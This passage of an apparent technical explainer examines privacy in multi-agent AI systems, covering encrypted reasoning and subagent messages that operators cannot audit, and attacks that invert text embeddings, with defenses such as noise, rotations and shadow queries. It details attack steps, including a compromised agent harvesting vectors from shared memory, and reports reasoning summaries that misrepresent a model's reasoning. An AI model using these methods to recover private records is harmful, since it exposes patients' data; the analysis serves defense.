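Some model switches happen without the clinic asking for them. When one of Anthropic's models refuses a request, a fallback model can take over, but no permitted fallback can read the refusing model's reasoning. A model from another provider can also take a turn, but it can exchange only ordinary text and tool calls.

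Binding a block to everything before it also interferes with ordinary editing. Developers shorten long conversations to save money, change the available tools or branch a conversation to try two approaches. Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to its session and its immediate predecessor instead of the complete transcript. For the block after block n, the associated data would include

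h = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

where H is a hash function, τₙ is the reasoning in block n, the salts are extra values mixed into the hashes, and ‖ means joining values together. A branch could continue from the last shared block. Removing a block from the middle would break a strict chain, so they suggest requiring only that the remaining blocks stay in order. They acknowledge that someone could still replay a whole session from the start, but a single stolen block would no longer be enough.

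The provider could store the trace on its own servers and send the customer a random identifier instead of ciphertext. A stolen log would then contain nothing to decrypt. But the provider would need more storage, and patient data from a clinic that chose zero data retention would be back on the provider's servers. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn, which some Qwen models offer as an option, but then the reasoning would not carry over to the next turn.

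An encrypted block is now of little use in the hand-off to the outside scheduling company. The scheduler has a different account and may use a different provider, so its model probably can't read the block. The clinic should leave blocks out of its messages, since they would give the scheduler no useful context but might expose the diagnosis if another flaw were found.

### Encrypted messages between agents

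OpenAI also encrypts some of what agents tell one another. *Multi-agent* describes a test feature for the GPT-5.6 models in which a lead agent creates subagents, gives them tasks and collects their results. The agents run on OpenAI's servers, and the developer's software receives a record of their messages in which the sender and recipient are readable but the content is encrypted. The developer can also see actions such as the creation of a subagent, along with the new task's name and any calls to the developer's own tools. Summaries of the agents' reasoning aren't available in this mode.

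OpenAI added the same kind of encryption to Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026. Codex had previously saved its instructions to subagents as readable text on the developer's computer. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026), a blog post that draws on Codex's public repository and press reports, dates the switch to a code change that OpenAI merged on June 5. Since then, the original text field has been empty, and a separate field has held the instructions as ciphertext that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

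On July 14, OpenAI removed task descriptions from Codex's list of agents. A release the same day made the new system, which encrypts messages, compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three, still used plaintext messages. Developers using Sol or Terra could still read what the subagents produced, but not the instructions the subagents had been given.

With this kind of encryption, the company that carries the messages can read them, but the customer who runs the agents can't. In end-to-end encryption, by contrast, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. If the clinic's coordinating agent worked this way and created a subagent to prepare a booking, the clinic could see that the agent had delegated the task, but not whether the instructions mentioned diabetes. The clinic also couldn't run a check like AgentLeak's, which depends on reading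 the messages.

### Secrecy or an audit trail?

OpenAI had not officially explained the change to Codex by mid-July. According to *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, developers mostly suspected that it was meant to prevent distillation. Reasoning is valuable for distillation. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on approximate reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The small model scored 76.0% on a math test, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. Anthropic argues that distillation can also be dangerous because the new model may gain capabilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks, without the original's safeguards.

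Secrecy also has some benefits for the clinic. It keeps a thief from reading copied logs and lets a model consider harmful or private information without showing it to every user. But the August results show how much that secrecy depends on the provider's checks, and the clinic can't test those checks or see what would be exposed if they failed.

The operator also needs to know what its agents did. If the scheduler receives a diagnosis it shouldn't have, the clinic has to find out which agent passed it on and why. It may need to show a regulator that its agents handled records properly. The provider might keep a readable copy for such cases, but *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed whether its compliance service for businesses keeps one.

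Summaries give auditors a poor substitute for the full record. Panfilov and colleagues recovered about five times as much reasoning as the summaries contained, and they found many summaries that misrepresented it. In one example, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's work on a math problem described an orderly calculation. The decoded trace showed that the model had recognized a known competition problem and stated the answer before doing any calculation.

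In June, a Codex user proposed that OpenAI keep delivering the message encrypted but also save a readable copy for audits. Other developers built a modified version of Codex that does this, but the request was still open in mid-July. The proposal would restore the audit trail, but it would also give every customer, including any who intend to train a competing model, the text that OpenAI apparently wants to hide. An instruction to a subagent probably reveals less about how a model reasons than a full trace does, so there is less reason to hide it from customers.

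OpenAI could encrypt the readable copy in the log with a key that belongs to the clinic, which would let the clinic's auditor read it while protecting it from anyone who stole the log. This would solve the clinic's problem but not OpenAI's, because the clinic could still use the text for distillation.

In the meantime, the clinic can coordinate the agents itself. Its own software would run each agent in a separate session, pass text between them and record each message before sending it. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* recommends this approach for Codex. It is more reliable than intercepting instructions inside Codex, where the clinic's software might capture them only after they are encrypted. The clinic would have to build and maintain the coordination that OpenAI's feature provides, but it could put a fixed form or a filter between the agents and choose who holds the key to the logs. The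 reasoning behind each message would remain encrypted, but the clinic could check everything the agents told each other.

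## Can text be recovered from its embedding?

An embedding's privacy depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the text from the numbers, because it has no key, unlike an encrypted reasoning block, which can't be read without one.

Agents share embeddings mainly for search. The clinic's agents might keep a common memory, where each stores notes with their embeddings so that the others can find them by meaning. The clinic might also rent a search service. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the customer sends such a service only embeddings. An agent turns its question into a vector and sends it to the service, which returns the number of the closest document. The customer then looks up that document in its own files. Because the service never receives any text, the clinic might conclude that no patient data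 reaches the service.

Agents that search the same memory must use the same embedding model, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. If the memory gives out its stored vectors, any of these agents can therefore embed a sentence of its choice and compare the result with them. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that inversion attacks usually assume the attacker has both the vectors and the model that made them. In a shared memory, a curious recipient may have both from the start.

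### Is there room for a sentence?

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers, which take up 49,152 bits at 32 bits each. A 70-character sentence takes up 560 bits at eight bits per character, so the vector has almost 88 times the space needed to store it. Even if only the sign of each number carried information, the vector would still have nearly three times the space needed.

*Memory Tokens* (2025) shows that a single vector can hold a whole text. The method adjusts one input vector until an unmodified language model, given only that vector, writes out the text word for word. But that vector is optimized only to reproduce the text. An embedding model for search learns to place similar texts close together, which doesn't obviously require it to preserve a name or a date.

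### Guess, compare, correct

In 2023, Morris and colleagues found that embeddings preserve such details anyway. Earlier attacks had recovered many of a text's words but not the text itself. Their method, vec2text, searches for the text x̂ whose embedding best matches the stolen vector e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the embedding model, and argmax means the text x that gives the highest value. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text starts with a guess and improves it:

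1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a language model to write each text from its vector. Given the stolen vector, this model writes a first guess.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
3. A program subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one to find how they differ.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a new guess.
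5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, for up to 50 rounds in the main test. A more thorough version tries several corrections in each round and continues with the closest ones.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954, and the first guess already included his name.

| Round | Similarity | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation |
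|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |

The third guess was missing only a comma. Between the second round and the fourth, the similarity rose by about 0.01, while the day and the town went from wrong to right. Details that help identify a person can depend on very small differences between vectors.

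Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on GTR-base, an open embedding model from 2021, using Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The thorough version recovered 92% of them exactly, while the first guess alone recovered none. Recovery depended heavily on comparing vectors. A version that followed one guess at a time recovered 52% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, but only 4.2% when the corrector was not given the guess's vector.

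They also tested Vec2text on 32-token extracts from clinical notes, in which other researchers had replaced the names removed for privacy with invented ones. It recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the extracts word for word. Many of the other extracts contained slight errors, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". Vec2text recovered general words such as "arrived" more often than specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

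### Does the result hold up?

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the attack models the original team had released. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, slightly more than the original 92%.

The results for OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 were harder to check. Morris and colleagues reported 61% exact recovery at about 32 tokens but never released the attack model they used, so Seputis and colleagues had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8%. On passages averaging 81 tokens, for which they had the right attack model, their result was 8.1%, compared with 8.0% in the original study. On several other collections they recovered less than Morris and colleagues had, perhaps because the original team had used other versions of the attack model and smaller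 samples.

Seputis and colleagues also embedded real passwords from a 2015 leak. The attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, but none from those of GTR-base. A password has little meaning for an embedding to represent, so the OpenAI vectors must also retain some spelling. An insurance number in one of the clinic's embedded notes may therefore be recoverable, even though it is only a string of characters.

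### How much do current commercial models reveal?

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text to attack two commercial models, text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces:

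| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts were instructions to a chatbot that contained words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patient records. Some followed stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control without the embedding, so we can't tell how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much the attack model could have guessed from common phrasing. They also trained each attack only once and didn't count how many names or numbers it recovered. The 47.4% is therefore not the chance of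 recovering a note about Ana Ruiz. The older test on clinical notes is closer to her case, though it used an older embedding model.

The lower rates don't mean that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Elaasar and Lopes recovered only 9% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, the same model that produced the 92% figure. They allowed at most five corrections and followed one guess at a time, whereas the earlier attack ran for 50 rounds with several guesses in each. The two studies also used different training texts, but much of the gap probably reflects how hard the attacker tried.

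Preparing the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker needs to do this only once per embedding model and can then use the result against anyone who uses that model. The OpenAI model produced the longest vectors of the three, but the models differ in too many other ways for the study to show that longer vectors made it easier to attack.

### Longer texts

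Recovery gets worse as texts get longer. Morris and colleagues scored the overlap between original and recovered words from 0 to 100. With text-embedding-ada-002, the score was 99 for Quora questions averaging 16 tokens, 86 for web passages averaging 72 tokens, and 52 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. That model returns 1,536 numbers for a text of any length, which is 96 per token for a 16-token question and 12 per token for a 128-token article.

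The drop is partly due to the attack, since Seputis and colleagues found that each attack model worked best at the length it was trained on, either 32 or 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens. A vector of fixed length can't preserve a text of unlimited length, but if the clinic embedded a full page of Ana Ruiz's record as one vector, it couldn't determine from these experiments how much an attacker could recover.

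Search systems often split long documents into short passages and embed each one separately, which may help an attacker because the passages are closer to the lengths at which inversion works well. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on search systems for language models, also describes a method that uses the connections between vectors retrieved together instead of inverting each one in isolation.

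Search queries are short, like the Quora questions, 66% of which vec2text recovered exactly. If the clinic's agent sends "morning slot for Ana Ruiz, diabetic" to a search service as a vector, the query may be easier to recover than the document it finds.

### What partial recovery gives away

A test of exact recovery would count a reconstruction such as "Ms. Ruiz is diabetic and likes to come early" as a failure, even though it would disclose the diagnosis. A high similarity score can also mislead, because a close reconstruction can still have the wrong name. In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but they warn that this doesn't measure how many sensitive details an attacker would get.

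An attacker who can use the embedding model can check uncertain details by embedding each possibility. Suppose a thief has a list of the clinic's 500 patients and knows that its notes follow the pattern "Ana Ruiz has diabetes and prefers mornings". With 200 possible conditions and a choice of mornings or afternoons, there are 200,000 candidate sentences. Embedding them all would cost about 20 cents, assuming ten tokens each and the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues give ($0.0001 per 1,000 tokens). The correct sentence would match the stolen vector almost perfectly. This method needs no trained attack model, but it would be less reliable if the thief also had to guess the wording.

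### Attacks that need a few matched pairs

Morris and colleagues trained their main attack on 5 million passages with their vectors. Later attacks need much less.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, used at most 1,000 matched pairs, each consisting of a text and the victim's vector for it. The attacker first trains a model to write text from the vectors of its own embedding model, using 150,000 public texts. It then embeds the leaked texts with its own embedding model and looks for a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into its own. The best W minimizes

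Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

where vᵢ is the victim's vector for leaked text i and aᵢ is the attacker's. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a one-step solution, W = V⁺A. V and A contain the two sets of vectors as rows, and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that don't have one. The attacker multiplies each remaining stolen vector by W and gives the result to its text-writing model.

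Chen and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 100. An attack with a single pair, which they describe as partially successful, scored only about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. With 30 pairs the score passed 20, and with 1,000 it reached 41 for two OpenAI models. Vec2text stayed below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. The text-writing model scored only 54 even on the attacker's own vectors, so a better model could probably recover more from the same pairs.

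The attack was weaker on unfamiliar kinds of text, where scores fell to between 15 and 22. It also recovered specific facts less well than general content. With OpenAI's vectors, it scored 34 out of 100 on names of organizations and 14 on dates. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for people's names.

A compromised agent might be able to create matched pairs of text and embeddings itself, without a leak. If it can write to the clinic's shared memory and read the vectors back, it can store 1,000 sentences of its own and collect the embedding for each.

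### Attacks that need access to the embedding model

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, need no leaked pairs and no training in advance. Their attacker has a stolen vector and can send texts to the embedding model that produced it, as any customer of a commercial provider can. An ordinary language model with 0.6 billion parameters builds up the hidden text one token at a time. Each token involves four steps:

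1. The language model proposes many possible next tokens, and the attacker embeds the resulting fragments with its own embedding model.
2. The attacker sends a selection of the fragments to the victim's embedding model.
3. The vectors that come back provide new matched pairs, which the attacker uses to update a conversion matrix.
4. Using the matrix, the attacker estimates how close the other fragments are to the stolen vector. It keeps the ten that best combine closeness with natural wording.

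The matrix in step 3 is

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ

where E contains the attacker's vectors for all the fragments sent so far, Ẽ contains the victim's vectors for the same fragments, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ penalizes large entries in W, which keeps the solution stable when there are few pairs. ALGEN fits one matrix and applies it to every stolen vector. Zero2Text fits a new matrix for each stolen vector, using fragments that should increasingly resemble the hidden text.

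On medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 25.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 14.2 for ALGEN. ALGEN was at a disadvantage because it had to learn its matrix from a different kind of text. Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 fragments per text, or about 13,900 tokens, which would have cost roughly a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price.

At this level of accuracy, an attacker learns what a text is about and some of its details. In one example, the original text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction got the protocol's name and purpose right, but added that it was the most widely used in the industry, which the original didn't say. A similar reconstruction of Ana Ruiz's note might reveal that she has diabetes and also lead an attacker to believe something false about her.

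Thousands of queries might attract the provider's attention. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a trained model that reconstructs text from the vector alone, without embedding any guesses.

### Attacks that need only the vectors

A thief who copies a database may find vectors with no text and no indication of which model made them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even these vectors can reveal private information. Two embedding models give the same sentence different numbers, but the same sentences tend to be close together in both. If notes about diabetes are close to notes about insulin in one model's space, they probably are in the other's. The paper's method, vec2vec, uses this shared structure to translate vectors from the unknown model into the space of a model the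 attacker has, without needing any text embedded by both models.

Vec2vec trains a neural network that converts vectors from either model into a common intermediate form, and from there into either model's space. The training has four goals:

- Translated vectors should look genuine. Other networks learn to tell them from real ones, and the translator learns to fool those networks.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started. If F₁ translates in one direction and F₂ in the other, training minimizes ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
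- A vector that passes through the intermediate form and returns to its own space should stay the same.
- Vectors that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

In the main test, Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for each model. They then translated 8,192 vectors at a time and compared each one with the second model's real vectors for the same texts. The closest real vector was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training texts, the rate was 1% to 60% for models built on different base networks.

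Next, the team tried to infer diseases from the translated records by comparing them with 2,673 disease descriptions. For models with different base networks, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. When two models shared a base network, translation was often unnecessary. In the best case, comparing one model's untranslated record vectors with another's disease vectors found a correct disease for 98% of records.

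Full reconstruction was much rougher. In a sample of 50 emails, GPT-4o judged that the text recovered for the best pair of models revealed some information about 80% of them. Revealing some information is a low bar. One recovered text mentioned an "upcoming expense statement" where the original said that an expense report was ready for approval.

The vec2vec attack needs many vectors. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches was 92% with a million vectors from the unknown model and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. A small clinic's database might therefore be too small for the attack in its 2025 form, while a hospital's would probably be large enough.

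### Finding out which model made the vectors

Unlabeled vectors may not stay unidentified for long. Their length already narrows the possibilities, since GTR-base returns 768 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and text-embedding-3-small 1,536.

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified a search system's embedding model without seeing any vectors at all. Their attacker asks the system a question and notes which documents it returns. The attacker then runs the same question on the same documents with each candidate model and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

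J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

S_v is the set of documents from the victim's system, and S_c is the set from the candidate. J is 1 if the two sets are identical, so a lower value rules the candidate out.

The researchers tested 13 open models on a collection of web passages, retrieving three documents per question. Of 7,433 questions written by a language model, 1,249 were each enough to tell all the models apart. With five documents per question, that number rose to 4,547. Strings of random letters also worked. In a test with AnythingLLM, an open-source application for questioning documents, the language model generally refused to answer such strings, but the application still displayed the retrieved documents.

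To identify the embedding model, the attacker needs a copy of the documents, and the model has to be among the candidates. An outsider wouldn't have the clinic's private notes. But if the clinic's agents also search public treatment guidelines with the same model, an outsider who can query that system could identify the model. If the model is publicly available, a thief who has only the clinic's unlabeled vectors could then use vec2text or Zero2Text on them.

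## What protects an embedding that has to be shared?

Search works only if similar texts have similar vectors, and inversion attacks exploit the same property. Any change the clinic makes to its embeddings therefore has to disrupt the attack more than it disrupts the search. The clinic can add noise, apply a secret transformation, or store the vectors of other texts in place of the sensitive ones. It can also keep the vectors to itself and share only search results.

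### Adding noise

Metric differential privacy, which can blur a patient's age, also works on embeddings. In the local version, the clinic adds noise before the vector leaves its servers, so it doesn't have to trust the database. The guarantee has the same form as for ages, but d is now the distance between two embeddings. Either embedding is at most e^(ε·d) times as likely as the other to produce any given noisy vector. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means more noise and stronger protection.

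Suppose two versions of a note about Ana Ruiz differ only in the diagnosis, diabetes or asthma, and their embeddings are 0.3 apart. With a privacy budget of 1, the diabetes note is at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely as the asthma note to produce any given noisy vector, so a reader who sees the vector learns little about the diagnosis. With a budget of 10, the limit is e^3, or about 20.

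How much a given budget ε protects depends on the embedding model. If one model's vectors are twice as long as another's, the distances between them also double, so the same ε protects less. Sharing a note repeatedly with fresh noise also weakens the guarantee, because a reader can average out some of the noise. If the clinic shares one note five times at ε = 10, the guarantee is only as strong as for a single release at ε = 50.

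The standard method adds equal noise in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, built SPARSE to concentrate the noise where it matters. It has three steps:

1. The owner lists the sensitive words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE collects sentences that contain them and makes a copy of each sentence without them.
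2. It learns a score between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the embedding. High scores go to the few dimensions that best distinguish the original sentences from the copies.
3. It adds more noise to the dimensions with high scores and less to the others.

The probability of a noise vector z is proportional to

exp(−ε·√(z₁²/s₁ + … + zₙ²/sₙ))

where sᵢ is the rescaled score of dimension i. If every sᵢ is 1, this is the standard method.

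Tsai and colleagues attacked the noisy vectors with vec2text. They measured leakage as the share of sensitive words the attack predicted correctly, and usefulness as the score on a sentence-similarity test.

| Budget ε | Leakage, equal noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Usefulness, equal noise | Usefulness, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
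| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3 | 74.3 |

SPARSE was better than equal noise at every budget, but its advantage was small at the budgets that preserved most of the usefulness. The trade-off was similar for searching financial texts. At ε = 10, SPARSE cut leakage from 77.4% to 31.6%, but the search score fell by about 30%. At ε = 20, the search score fell by only 3%, but the attack still recovered 53.4% of the sensitive words.

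On real clinical notes at ε = 10, SPARSE reduced disease leakage from 70.4% to 18.3% and symptom leakage from 82.8% to 29.4%. Equal noise reduced disease leakage to 23.3%.

Vec2text may not be the best attack on noisy vectors. A simpler attack only predicts whether each word was in the text. It recovered fewer sensitive words than vec2text when there was no noise (53.2%), but more than vec2text from SPARSE's vectors at ε = 10 (29.6%).

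SPARSE also depends on what the owner lists. In tests on single words, it reduced leakage of the listed word by 61% to 76%, of similar words by 36% to 46%, and of unrelated words by 12% to 29%. If the clinic lists diseases but not addresses, the addresses get little protection.

The formal guarantee has the same weakness. Tsai and colleagues describe it as comparable to the guarantee for equal noise, up to constant factors, but these factors can be large. Their settings allow sᵢ to be as low as one millionth. If two notes differ only in a dimension with that value, the exponent in the guarantee is 1,000 times larger than with equal noise.

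### Did noise stop ALGEN?

Chen and colleagues tested several protections against their attack, ALGEN, which needs at most 1,000 matched pairs of texts and vectors. The table shows their results for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on 200 film reviews. Reconstruction is the ROUGE-L score of the recovered text, which is 100 for a perfect copy. Accuracy is how often a classifier trained on the protected vectors correctly labelled reviews as positive or not.

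| Protection | Reconstruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 92% |
| Shuffling the order of the numbers | 17.7 | 91.5% |
| Secret linear transform | 15.8 | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.01 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.05 | 9.4 | 82.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 12 | 6.0 | 94.5% |
| Random vectors, for comparison | 6.6 | 56.5% |

Differential privacy stopped the attack completely, as measured by reconstruction score. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the protections worked, and they object to differential privacy because reconstruction kept more than a quarter of its unprotected score. But random vectors, which contain nothing about the reviews, scored just as high, so the remaining score reflects chance overlap between texts.

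That doesn't make the noisy vectors safe to share. The classifier still identified positive reviews about as well as it did without noise, so the vectors had kept information that ALGEN failed to extract. An attacker might therefore be able to train a classifier that detects diabetes from noisy vectors.

How much noise reduces accuracy also depends on the task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gaussian noise at level 0.05 cut accuracy from 74.5% to 49.5%, not far above the 40.5% for random vectors.

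### A secret rotation

Unlike noise, a rotation can hide the original numbers without affecting search at all. Take two embeddings with only two numbers each, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Now choose a secret rotation R of about 53 degrees, which turns any vector (x, y) into

(0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

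This turns a into (0.6, 0.8) and b into (0, 1). The similarity of the new vectors is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as before. Rotation preserves similarity in any number of dimensions, so if the clinic rotates both its stored notes and its search queries, every search returns the same results.

A thief without the rotation can't run vec2text directly on the vectors. But anyone who knows that (1, 0) became (0.6, 0.8) can work out the angle, and one such pair is enough in two dimensions. For embeddings with n numbers, an attacker can put n original vectors into the columns of a matrix X and their rotated versions into the columns of Y. Since Y = RX,

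R = YX⁻¹

as long as no original vector is a combination of the others. For text-embedding-3-small, 1,536 pairs reveal the whole rotation. Fewer pairs reveal what it does to any combination of the known vectors, which may be enough for an approximate attack.

An attacker can get the original vectors by sending texts to the embedding model, which Elaasar and Lopes assume is possible with any commercial provider. A compromised agent could get the rotated versions by storing the same texts in the clinic's shared memory and reading the vectors back.

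ALGEN doesn't need to find R first, because the least-squares fit that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's also reverses any rotation the victim applied. This is why the secret linear transform in the table lowered reconstruction only from 20.2 to 15.8.

An attacker may not need matched pairs either. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses secret rotations to protect text sent to a hosted model, but acknowledges that they don't rule out attacks that first learn how the original and rotated spaces line up. Vec2vec learns such an alignment for embeddings by using the distances between vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged. *SHARD* (2026) proposes a search method designed to resist this kind of alignment, but doesn't claim end-to-end privacy.

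The key can also leak. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examines embeddings that a database has marked as deleted but still stores. The researchers rotated 500 of them and ran vec2text, which scored 7.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. After they reversed the rotation with the secret matrix that serves as the key, the score rose to 21.5, about the same as for vectors that had never been rotated (20.7). They point out that anyone who can read the server's configuration files can copy the matrix from them. The clinic could keep the matrix on a different machine, but every agent that searches the memory would need access to it or to a program that applies it.

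### Learned transforms and keys

A neural network can learn a more complicated transformation than a rotation. Researchers have tested this mainly on input embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token of a prompt. The clinic would look up these vectors itself, transform them and send them to the company hosting the model. The company would never receive the text, but it would have to accept vectors instead.

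In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, Roopa and Roopa (2026) tried this in October with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They trained a small network to turn each vector away from its original direction while keeping the model's answers the same. On 1,490 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. The drop is the net result of 68 right answers becoming wrong and 45 wrong answers becoming right. The model had been almost undecided on most of the 68 that became wrong.

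The model's table of input vectors is public, so the simplest attack looks up the closest entry for each transformed vector. On 96 short prompts, this attack failed for 59.7% of the tokens. A slightly better attack recovered all 2,794 tokens in the same prompts:

1. The attacker runs texts of its own through a copy of the transform and records how far each vector moves.
2. It finds the 64 directions that account for most of the movement.
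3. It removes those directions from the intercepted vectors and looks up the closest entries in the table, treated in the same way.

The attack works because the network can move a vector in at most 1,024 of its 5,120 dimensions, which leaves most of the original unchanged. Keeping the network secret would not help, because the attacker doesn't need the clinic's own copy. Roopa and Roopa trained several versions, gave the attacker one and the victim another, and recovered every token in all 42 pairings.

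This transform had no key. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, had already tested a similar one in which each user's secret key changes how the vectors move. They attacked Qwen3-32B with full knowledge of the transform, and counted a success when the attack identified an original token:

| Attacker's situation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The transform uses no key | 100% |
| The attacker has the wrong key | 0% |
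| The attacker has the correct key | 100% |

The key worked only because the training explicitly rewarded different results for different keys. Without that reward, the network did not use the key, and an attacker with the wrong key succeeded every time.

OSNIP had little effect on accuracy or speed in tests. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 74.8% with the transform and 74.7% without it, and the transform added about a millisecond per prompt on a smaller model. But the 0% result doesn't apply to every attack. When Cao and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with those for each possible token, they recovered 19% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the layer. Most were common words such as "the", but the rate was still 7% to 18% excluding those. The host computes the hidden states, so it could try this attack without any key.

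Testing with a wrong key also doesn't cover every attacker who lacks the correct one. A compromised agent might be able to run texts of its choice through the clinic's transform without seeing the key, and Roopa and Roopa found no study in this area that tests their chosen-text attack against a keyed transform. The host also writes the answer and can read it, so hiding the prompt achieves little if the answer says that Ana Ruiz should see a diabetes specialist.

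### Storing questions in place of notes

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* proposes a method called SHAQ, which keeps each document's embedding out of the database. A language model writes ten questions or search phrases that the document would answer. The clinic stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order and keeps a list of which document each belongs to. When an agent searches, the database finds the closest shadow queries, and the list is used to look up their documents. The clinic has to keep that list away from anyone who might steal the vectors, because the random order offers no protection to someone who has both.

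The researchers tested SHAQ against vec2text on ten collections, using documents cut to 32 tokens. They scored the word overlap between the recovered text and the original from 0 to 100. The average score was 91 with no protection, 40 with Gaussian noise and 27 with SHAQ.

They then assumed an attacker who knew about the method. This attacker gathered shadow queries that seemed to belong together, recovered each one, and asked a language model to reconstruct the document. The average score rose to 34, and the highest for any collection was 45.

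Search quality changed little in most collections. The standard ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by up to 0.04 in some and fell by up to 0.07 in others. The main drawback is that the clinic has to run a language model on every document and store ten vectors for each.

The low overlap scores don't mean that the sensitive facts are safe. A shadow query has to mention what people will search for, and the ten queries together contained 48% to 80% of a document's tokens, depending on the collection. In the paper's example, one shadow query for a study of a protein in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is whether the protein reduces tumor burden in that disease. Someone who recovered only this query would know the subject of the study and might guess its main finding.

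For Ana Ruiz's note, a likely shadow query is "diabetic patients who prefer mornings", and another might include her name. The clinic could tell the language model to leave out names and diagnoses, but then its own agents couldn't find the note by searching for her name or diagnosis. SHAQ also doesn't protect the queries that agents send. A database that receives the embedding of "morning slot for Ana Ruiz, diabetic" can still try to invert it.

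### Keeping the vectors behind a service

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by never giving its vectors to other agents, so they have no vectors to invert. Instead, an agent sends its question as text to a search service that the clinic runs. The service embeds the question, searches only the notes that this agent may read, and returns the permitted text or fields.

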